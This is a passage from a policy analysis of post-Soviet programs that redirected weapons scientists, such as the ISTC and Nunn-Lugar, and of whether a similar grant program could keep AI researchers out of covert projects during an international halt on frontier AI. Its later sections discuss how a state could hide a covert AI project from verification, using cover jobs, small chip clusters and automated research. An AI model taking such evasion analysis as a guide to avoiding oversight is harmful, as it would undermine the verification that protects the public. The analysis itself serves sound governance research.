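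Schweitzer thinks the center's lack of a champion in the government was probably decisive. The Academy of Sciences was the natural replacement for Rosatom, but according to WMD Junction it was uninterested and lacked enough influence or access to sensitive sites. Scientists had gained the most from the center, but they no longer had the political power to protect it. In 1986 half the members of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling body, had trained and worked as scientists or engineers, whereas by 2010 many of the most powerful politicians came from the security services.

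The withdrawal took almost five years. Medvedev's office first announced that Russia would leave in six months, which put about 350 Russian projects in doubt. In December 2010 the funders asked Russia to stay at least until the end of 2014 so that the projects could finish, according to the ISTC's *Statement of the 52nd Governing Board* (2010). In June 2011 Russia agreed to complete every project with approved funding and to keep the agreement in force until it left, according to the *Statement of the 53rd Governing Board*. A diplomatic note of 13 July 2011 set the departure for 2015. Russia evidently cared more about ending the arrangement than about stopping the research, which was already paid for.

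Closing the office raised questions that the founders had not settled. The ISTC legally owned the equipment it had bought for Russian institutes, and giving it to them could have created a tax bill, which the funders refused to pay. They raised the problem in 2011 and were still raising it in December 2013. Meanwhile, the board allowed most equipment to be written off two years after a project closed instead of five. The center also had to collect a loan from a Russian company, negotiate over its building and ask Russia to find jobs for its staff, according to the ISTC's *Statement of the 54th Governing Board* and later board statements.

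The Moscow office stopped work after 15 July 2015. Its records on Russian projects went to two Russian archives, according to the ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*. Those records presumably include much of what a historian would need to judge the program, such as who received grants and what kind of weapons experience they had declared. The board had drafted rules to let approved outsiders consult them, but Russia, which never wanted to give foreigners a list of its weapons experts, holds the files.

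### The end of Nunn-Lugar in Russia

The ISTC had its own treaty, but most other American threat reduction in Russia depended on the Nunn-Lugar "umbrella" agreement of 1992. That agreement gave the two governments a legal basis for destroying missiles and chemical weapons and for securing nuclear material. They extended it in 1999 and 2006, and the last extension ran until June 2013.

In July 2012 the United States began talks on another extension. Collina's *Nunn-Lugar Program's Future Uncertain* reports that Senator Lugar said after a visit to Russia that the American draft was almost identical to the existing text and might cause trouble because it did not address Russian concerns about liability. The agreement protected the US government and its contractors from nearly all claims for accidents. Liability had also played a part in the end of the NCI.

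On 10 October 2012, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that Russia did not want another extension. He told the news agency Interfax that Russia's "financial capabilities are now substantially bigger" and that it wanted a relationship between equals (The Moscow Times, 2012). The Foreign Ministry asked for "a more modern legal framework."

The two governments signed a replacement on 14 June 2013, three days before the old agreement expired, according to the White House's *United States and the Russian Federation Sign New Bilateral Framework* (2013). It placed the remaining work under a 2003 agreement that other countries had used to help Russia with nuclear waste. Work on protecting nuclear material and converting research reactors to less dangerous fuel could continue. Russia took over the destruction of its missiles and chemical weapons and its full cost, according to Horner and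 Collina's *Nunn-Lugar Program Scaled Back*. Russia also gained the right to take a liability claim to court if the two governments could not settle it within 90 days.

Later in 2013 the two governments signed a separate agreement on nuclear research as equal partners, each paying its own costs, according to the Department of Energy's *United States, Russia Sign Agreement to Further Research and Development Collaboration*. This was much closer to what Russia had said it wanted, but it had little time to develop. After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the governments started no new joint threat reduction projects, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian-U.S. Cooperative Threat Reduction Beyond Nunn-Lugar and Ukraine* (2014).

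### Why Russia ended the programs

Russian and American officials gave similar public explanations, saying that Russia had recovered and that the relationship should become more equal. A State Department official called the 2013 framework a continuation "in a different form," but some current and former congressional staff saw it as the end of Nunn-Lugar.

Outside experts in the United States put more weight on pride and secrecy. The journalist David Hoffman thought Russian resentment at depending on American money had finally surfaced. Paul Walker, a former congressional staff member, suspected that Russia no longer thought the small sums justified having foreigners at its most sensitive military sites. Kevin Ryan, a retired American general, said that the FSB and the FBI both worried that joint projects might reveal secrets, but that the Russians considered the risk greater.

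Russia's explanation is credible but incomplete. Foreign money no longer mattered much to most institutes, and many of their directors said so. But wealth alone would not have forced Russia to leave, because it could have stayed and paid its share. In 2013 it stayed in projects run by Rosatom but removed those of its Defense Ministry, where foreign access was most sensitive, which suggests that access was also a reason. Access was mostly one-way, which Russia had tolerated when it needed the money. The Arms Control Association points out that Russians did not get the same view of American weapons sites under Nunn-Lugar, since Russia was not paying for work there.

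### What the donors lost

By Schweitzer's count, more than 30,000 former weapons scientists had taken part in ISTC projects. American defense auditors examined at least 15 percent of the active US-funded projects each year. In Russia, these contacts and audits ended with the center's last projects there.

Donors had already lost track of many people who left their institutes, and graduation deliberately ended regular contact. So when Russia withdrew, donors lost up-to-date information about the institutes more than a reliable record of where former weapons scientists worked.

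The loss differed between biological and nuclear sites. The 2013 framework did not cover biological weapons sites, but the Arms Control Association thought this mattered less than it seemed because Russia had already severely restricted access to them. Joint work on protecting nuclear material could continue for a while at nuclear institutes, although Americans dealt more with security and technical staff there than with the scientists whom grants had supported.

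WMD Junction also expressed regret at the loss of Russian colleagues who could argue for cooperation at home. Soviet physicists had helped persuade their government to accept a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963. In 1986 they worked with a private American group to set up earthquake sensors near nuclear test sites, showing that each side could check on the other. Grants could keep such people in touch with foreigners but not restore their influence in the Kremlin.

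### Iraq and Libya

The United States tried the same method in Iraq after invading in 2003. On 18 December 2003 the State Department announced a two-year program to find civilian work for Iraqi weapons experts. Its stated goals were to keep the experts from helping countries of concern and to use their skills in rebuilding Iraq (Boucher, 2003, *Redirection of Iraqi Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Experts*). According to the White House assessment, Iran, and possibly other countries, had reportedly approached Iraqi weapons scientists.

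The official who set up the program told the United States Institute of Peace that it ran through a new center in Baghdad, outside the fortified Green Zone. United Press International's *120 Iraqi scientists no more make weapons* (2005) reported that the program had employed about 120 scientists by January 2005. The State Department had pledged roughly $2 million toward the center. The American-led occupation authority proposed a larger effort, costing $102 million to $113 million over several years, but NTI found it difficult to trace how much money went to keeping scientists employed.

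The Energy Department ran its own projects in Iraq from 2004. By May 2007 it had spent about $2.7 million and approved 29 projects, including work on salt-tolerant wheat and radioactive material in Baghdad's water supply. The State Department's *Redirection of Iraqi Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Experts Short-term Program* (2003) had promised to prepare experts for private jobs. But officials at the laboratory managing most of the Energy Department's projects told GAO that few of the projects had any commercial potential. Iraq was too dangerous for anyone to plan beyond the short term.

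Libya, by contrast, had a working government that was still paying its former weapons scientists, about 200 of whom the Energy Department considered a proliferation risk. The department therefore concentrated on converting their workplaces to other work. It helped the former nuclear research center at Tajura turn to desalination and water chemistry, and planned to finish by 2009.

The Russian method combined pay for people whose employers had run out of money with civilian research that their institutes were equipped to do. Libya needed only the civilian research. Iraq needed both, but it lacked the safety and functioning institutes that had made research grants practical in Russia.

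### The two centers in 2026

The ISTC survived Russia's departure because Kazakhstan offered it a home and the other former Soviet members wanted to keep their projects. Canada gave notice that it was leaving in May 2013, according to the ISTC (2013). That December the European Union, Japan, Norway, South Korea and the United States attended the board meeting as funders. Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Russia, which had not yet left, also took part. Kazakhstan provided space at Nazarbayev University in Astana, and a new agreement signed there on 9 December 2015 made the country the official host, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*.

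The center's work had already begun to differ from its work in the 1990s. In March 2014 it trained 218 specialists at a Kazakh institute for dangerous diseases. Such training can make laboratories safer and maintain contact with the people who work in them, but it does not replace a salary.

The STCU remained in Ukraine, where Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 again left many scientists short of money. On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum directing agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies "as soon as possible." The list, published in the Federal Register as part of *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), includes the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine but not the ISTC. Science|Business' *US withdraws from multiple global research and technology organisations* (2026) reported doubts about whether the president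 could leave such bodies without Congress.

The State Department also had a smaller program that did not depend on either center's membership. The department's notice for fiscal year 2024 offered research support to Ukrainian scientists, and to others who had emigrated from the former Soviet Union, if they had skills relevant to weapons and were displaced or in financial trouble. The program reached people the older ones had usually missed. The 2025 notice (State Department, 2025) limited it to fields with "direct and immediate relevance" to nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles, advanced weapons and related new technologies.

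## Could a similar program keep AI experts out of covert projects?

If states agreed to stop developing more capable AI, thousands of researchers could lose their jobs, and each government would worry that another was hiring them for a covert project. Paying them to do permitted work might keep some of them out of foreign or private projects. A program like this would help much less if their own government ran the covert project, because that government could keep the people it needed out of the program. AI systems are also taking over parts of AI research, so a covert project may eventually need few human experts.

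### The proposals so far

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, propose a treaty led by the United States and China. They believe that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, could cause human extinction if anyone builds it too early.

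Their treaty would ban using more than 10²⁴ computing operations to train an AI model. Anyone who owned a cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. (Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.) The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, since better algorithms would otherwise gradually undo the limits on chips.

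Article IX covers the people who might do such research. Each state would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighboring fields and to punish banned work. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. A researcher's home state could oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct.

The article itself provides for penalties but not salaries. The idea of paying researchers appears only in the notes, where Scher and colleagues cite the ISTC as a precedent for monitoring researchers' employment and offering incentives to experts whom the agreement puts out of work. In the notes to Article VIII, they also cite Project Overcast, a secret program that recruited German rocket engineers to work for the United States after the Second World War.

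Neither precedent fits very well. The ISTC monitored people's work on its own projects, but not their other jobs. Overcast kept experts away from a rival, but the United States also wanted their skills for itself, so the program was closer to a government recruiting for its own project than to redirection.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check or support compliance with a research ban. They include interviews, protection for whistleblowers, outreach to researchers, and sting operations in which a fake recruiter offers someone a job on a covert project. None involves paying researchers to do permitted work. The closest is a reward for whistleblowers, modeled on a program at the US financial regulator that has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Scher left out the approaches he thought least promising, so he may have considered salaries and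 rejected them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to verify rules on large-scale AI, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. The paper suggests regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors, so that an employer could not easily keep a potential whistleblower from talking. These meetings would provide some of the contact that the ISTC's grants did, but no funding.

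Researchers disagree about how well such measures would work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes whistleblower programs and interviews as likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. The Soviet record supports the more cautious view. Tens of thousands of people worked in the secret biological weapons program, so a large workforce does not guarantee that foreigners will hear about a violation quickly.

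### How the conditions compare

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She argues that comparing the two fields can be useful even where they differ, because the differences can show which policies would fail. Several of the differences below affect whether a grant could change what an expert does.

| Condition | Soviet weapons scientists in the early 1990s | AI experts during a halt |
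|---|---|---|
| Number | 500 to nearly 1 million, depending on who counts | About 150 to tens of millions, depending on who counts |
| Pay | About $100 a month, often late | High before the halt, uncertain afterward |
| Legal demand for their skills | Weak, especially in closed cities | Probably strong |
| Likely recruiters | Countries such as Iran and North Korea | Their own government, states outside the agreement, private groups |
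| Physical bottleneck | Plutonium or enriched uranium for nuclear weapons | Large clusters of AI chips |
| How fast knowledge ages | Slowly | Fast before the halt, probably slowly during it |

**Number.** Estimates of the number of AI experts vary as widely as estimates of Soviet weapons scientists did. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget to develop a leading model. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 contributors named in publications on six models, then allowed for companies that publish less. They also mention about 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions with at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

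A first list of AI experts would be much easier to draw up. Russia would not name its weapons scientists, but many AI researchers have put their names on papers. A rule as simple as Soros's could enroll anyone listed as a contributor to a leading model, though it would miss people at secretive companies and anyone whom a government had told not to publish.

A $200 monthly grant could double or triple a Russian researcher's income. Replacing the salary of an AI researcher who had earned $500,000 a year would cost about 200 times as much as the average ISTC grant, without adjusting for inflation. Many AI researchers would also have savings, so they would be under less immediate financial pressure than scientists at Arzamas-16 who had gone months without wages.

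Under the draft treaty, companies could keep running existing AI models, and researchers could build narrow systems for purposes such as drug discovery, climate modeling and robotics. Many experts could therefore find legal work without help. Some of that work would keep their skills current, as Danilenko's diamond business probably did for him. A researcher who trains models to predict how drugs behave would still use many of the skills a covert project would need.

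**Recruiters.** Scher considers secret state projects, established AI companies, and academics or small groups who might be motivated by ideology. A salary from the program is unlikely to stop someone who continues banned research because he believes in it. It might keep a researcher who has lost his job from accepting an offer from a state outside the agreement.

A bomb designer cannot build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make secretly. A covert AI project would need chips, but perhaps not many at first. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half the algorithmic innovations in two leading models with less computing power than eight H100 chips. That is half the draft treaty's limit of 16, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. In this respect AI research is more like biological weapons research,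 which can also use small amounts of ordinary equipment.

But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones. A covert project would need far more chips to find out which ideas are worth using and then train a powerful model with them. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find data centers with about 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about those with 1,000. A group of experts could therefore make some progress undetected, but would be easier to catch when they tried to use it.

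In recent years, the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, someone using two-year-old methods needs about nine times as much computing power as someone using the latest ones. An expert who left a competitive industry would soon fall behind.

A halt would make experts' knowledge go out of date more slowly. Scher guesses that once frontier research became illegal, effort on it would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress slowed roughly as much, someone who knew the best methods when the halt began would still know nearly the best methods several years later. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades, so a program that pays people until their knowledge is out of date might have to pay them for a very long time.

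### The case for paying AI experts

Governments would have more warning than they did in 1991. The Soviet collapse surprised the donors, and the ISTC paid nobody for more than two years afterward. Negotiators planning to outlaw a line of work know roughly when people will lose their jobs, so they could have salaries ready on the first day, before an outside recruiter makes an offer.

The most important experts are few enough that a program's staff could know each one. A few dozen interviewers could talk to each of the 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies once a year.

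Regular contact might matter more than the salaries. American officials heard about some of Iran's offers through their contacts with Russian biologists. Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to work in countries like Iran, though the grants may not have been the reason. AI researchers already have many foreign colleagues, so the program would need to maintain these ties after the conferences and joint papers had stopped.

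Compensation could also make the ban more acceptable. A researcher who loses his career because of a treaty has a grievance, even if he agrees with the reasons for the treaty. Compensation would give him a respectable alternative to working in secret, though it would not remove the grievance.

### High pay, small experiments and automated research

The strongest objection on cost is that most of the money would go to people who would have obeyed the law anyway. Suppose a program paid 10,000 researchers $500,000 each, or $5 billion a year, and that between 1 and 10 percent of them would otherwise have continued banned research. Scher's range is for total effort, not for people, so this is only an illustration. Even if the payments persuaded all 100 to 1,000 of them to stop, the program would cost between $5 million and $50 million a year per person persuaded.

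The ISTC had the same problem, but its grants were small enough that donors could accept the waste. Equally imprecise grants would be much harder to justify at AI salaries.

A full salary also doesn't prevent part-time work, which the science centers' auditors could not track. An AI researcher could do the program's work during the day and run banned experiments at night on a small cluster at home. At 2025 prices, one year's payment of $500,000 would buy the 16 H100s that he could legally own without monitoring, so the program might end up paying for the equipment used in those experiments.

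Automation is a deeper problem because it could make the experts unnecessary. Scher and colleagues wrote that in August 2025 existing AI models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence research much by themselves. In June 2026, Scher wrote that humans were still important but would probably do a much smaller share of the work within several years. He expects AI systems to do much or perhaps all AI research by the time an agreement takes effect. A covert project would then need chips and a capable model, and it could run as many copies of the model as its chips allowed.

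Baker and colleagues think some people would probably remain even if AI systems did all the engineering, since someone would have to direct the project and maintain the data center. Those people could still become whistleblowers, but there would be fewer of them. The table shows how much the number of people matters if each person who knows about a covert project has the same small, independent chance of reporting it in a given year. The 287 and 85 are the numbers of contributors and core contributors OpenAI listed for GPT-4, while the smaller numbers and the chances of reporting are invented.

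| People who know about the project | Chance that someone reports it, at 1% each | Chance that someone reports it, at 2% each |
|---|---|---|
| 287 | 94% | More than 99% |
| 85 | 57% | 82% |
| 20 | 18% | 33% |
| 5 | 5% | 10% |

A program that doubled each person's willingness to report would help a lot with a project of 85 people. But if automation meanwhile cut the project to 20 people, the chance of a report would fall from 57 percent to 33 percent despite the program. The real chances could be lower, because a government would choose loyal people and watch them.

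Automation also changes whose help a covert project would need most. If a capable model can do the research, an engineer who can copy it from a company's computers may be more dangerous than the scientist who designed it. A program that enrolled only famous researchers would repeat the US government's early mistake of overlooking Soviet weapons technicians.

### When the experts' own government runs the covert project

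The ISTC worked with the host state, Russia, to keep foreign buyers from hiring weapons scientists. Russia distrusted the donors, but it also wanted to stop its missile designers from leaving for North Korea.

If a state ran a covert AI project, the government hosting the grant program would also be recruiting for the project. Scher and Thiergart assume that well-resourced states would be the main violators of an AI agreement. Such a state, if it had 10,000 AI researchers, could enroll 9,800 in the program and quietly keep the 200 it most wanted. The enrolled researchers could do honest work and answer every question truthfully without knowing about the project. The Soviet biological program showed how this could work, since donors got to know Vector and Obolensk well while the military laboratories stayed closed.

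Some of what helped redirection in Russia would then work against it. The patriotism that made scientists reluctant to help Iran could make an AI researcher willing to help his own country. Exit controls, which kept bomb designers away from foreign buyers, would keep a potential whistleblower away from foreign inspectors. The government could also outbid the program, or threaten a researcher who refused to join.

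China has already begun to restrict AI experts' travel, although no agreement limits AI development. In March 2025 Beijing reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States because it feared data leaks, theft and poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. By May 2026, some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials chose people by their importance to the country as well as by rank or employer. China had long imposed similar limits on nuclear scientists.

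The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that later in 2026 the government extended the approval rule to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. Both this report and the one from May rely on unnamed sources, and it is unclear how many people the rules cover.

Other rules are public. Since 15 September 2026, China has been able to ban citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). China's internet regulator said the rules were aimed at people involved in illegal activity, not ordinary travelers. In October the government proposed export limits on 23 AI-related technologies, according to CNews' *Китай ограничит вывоз технологий*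 (2026) ("China will restrict the export of technologies"), a Russian report citing Reuters. Under the proposal, foreigners could still use Chinese AI services online, but moving the underlying technology abroad would require permission.

China has ordinary commercial and security reasons to keep its experts and technology at home, so these restrictions are not evidence of a covert project. During a halt, the United States might welcome rules that kept Chinese researchers from joining a project in a third country. But the same rules would make it harder for a whistleblower to leave China. Scher and colleagues would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit, but a researcher whose wife and children need Beijing's permission to travel could not easily accept.

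American law could also hinder such a program. A US company already needs a license to share controlled technology with a foreigner, even inside the United States. An American researcher who described his past work to a Chinese program officer could break such a rule, much as Russian scientists risked breaking their country's secrecy law.

Another weakness of the draft treaty is that a state could not rely on an inspection to check a whistleblower's report. It could ask for a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another state, but the treaty's executive council would have to approve the request by consensus. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would learn something from the refusal, and could still use its intelligence services or impose sanctions.

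A register of experts could help a little. If 40 specialists in the same narrow field stopped attending meetings within a few months, inspectors would have a reason to ask where they had gone. The host could avoid suspicion by giving the specialists convincing cover jobs or by training new graduates who had never been on the register. Ordinary turnover would also hide a small project. If 10 percent of 10,000 people left the program each year, 150 recruits for a covert project would be hard to pick out among the 1,000 departures.

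For these reasons, a grant program cannot provide much assurance that a determined government isn't hiding a project. It might reveal a poorly hidden violation or give a frightened participant someone to report to. States would still need to find the chips, monitor how their owners use them and collect their own intelligence.

### A possible design and what it would cost

The design below assumes that the United States and China have signed something like the draft treaty, that they monitor most large clusters of chips, and that a serious covert project still needs some human experts. If AI systems can already do the research alone, the program's money would be better spent finding chips.

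**Whom to enroll.** The program would start with about 10,000 people: the 5,000 or so technical staff of the leading companies, and another 5,000 engineers who run large clusters, protect models or have recently left the field. People could qualify with employment records or a published contribution to a leading model, and could apply without their employer's support. These rules would avoid the gap that would have excluded Danilenko. The program would also include some of the technicians whom a covert project might need more as research becomes automated.

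A simple program would pay everyone a full salary. The pay levels in the table are assumptions. The $500,000 salary is meant to compete with private employers for many experts, though probably not for the most sought-after.

| People enrolled | At $200,000 each | At $500,000 each | At $1 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | $30 million | $75 million | $150 million |
| 5,000 | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |
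| 10,000 | $2 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| 70,000 | $14 billion | $35 billion | $70 billion |

These yearly costs cover only pay. If salaries made up 65 percent of the budget, as in the earlier estimate for an ISTC project, the program with 10,000 people at $500,000 each would cost about $7.7 billion a year. That is about six times what the United States spent in total from 1991 through 2008, by Weiner's count, to keep weapons expertise from spreading.

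Most AI experts would not need a full salary, because they could find legal work. A cheaper program would employ 2,000 people full-time at $500,000 a year and pay the other 8,000 a retainer of $50,000 a year to stay in contact and report job offers. The full-time salaries would cost $1 billion, or about $1.5 billion with equipment and other research costs, and the retainers would add $400 million. The total, about $1.9 billion a year, is a quarter of the cost of employing everyone. A covert project could outbid the retainer, but the program could keep in touch with people who had found other work, which the programs for Soviet scientists largely failed to do.

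The United States and China should each pay for their own researchers and share the cost for poorer countries. Russia came to resent programs that treated it as a recipient of aid, and an American program to buy the loyalty of Chinese researchers would look like espionage. Hatz describes a similar lesson from the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. According to one study in her review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

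If each government ran its own payments, however, the other would learn nothing. Both should pay into a joint office with American and Chinese staff that would pay researchers directly. The office could stop paying a researcher who refused to meet its staff, as the ISTC did when an institute would not show its project equipment. Stopping the payments would put little pressure on a government that wanted the researcher for itself, but the refusal would be on record.

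The agreement would itself create some jobs for AI experts. Baker and colleagues list many unsolved problems in verification, such as how to build devices that show what a data center's chips are doing without exposing company secrets. Scher suggests that inspectors review training code to check whether it uses new methods. AI experts are well suited to both tasks, and their work would be useful even if none of them had ever considered joining a covert project.

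Others could work on AI safety, since Scher and colleagues would keep the halt in place at least until researchers had a strong record of solving safety problems. Some safety research also helps make AI more capable, so the office would need to review projects in advance, as the ISTC's donors did. Verification work carries a similar risk, because people who learn how inspectors detect covert projects could use that knowledge to hide one.

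Everyone in the program would meet an American and a Chinese interviewer once a year, without employers or officials in the room. The interviewers would ask everyone the same short set of questions, so that no one's interview would run long and mark them as an informant. The draft treaty would let a researcher's home state oversee interviews, but few people would accuse their own government in front of one of its officials. If a state insisted on having an official present, inspectors should treat the answers as weak evidence.

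These meetings would cost about $15 million a year, or less than 1 percent of the cheaper program's budget, assuming $300,000 for each interviewer. A pair of interviewers seeing two people a day for 200 days a year could meet 400 people, so 25 pairs could cover all 10,000. The interviews would therefore provide most of the visibility for a small part of the spending. If governments could not agree on salaries, they should still fund the interviews.

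**When to stop.** A program for AI experts should decide when to end support for each person, not for whole institutes as the State Department did. After three years, it could move a researcher who had found stable legal work from a full salary to a retainer. It could end the retainer once the researcher's knowledge was no longer useful to a covert project, which might take a long time if the halt had also kept the field from advancing. Over 20 years, the cheaper program would cost about $38 billion at constant prices.

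The office should also review the program every two years. It could award some retainers by lottery and compare how many job offers the recipients and the other applicants report in anonymous surveys. If AI systems became able to do the banned research with only a handful of people, the office should end most of the salaries and spend the money on finding undeclared chips. It should keep interviewing the people who build and run data centers.
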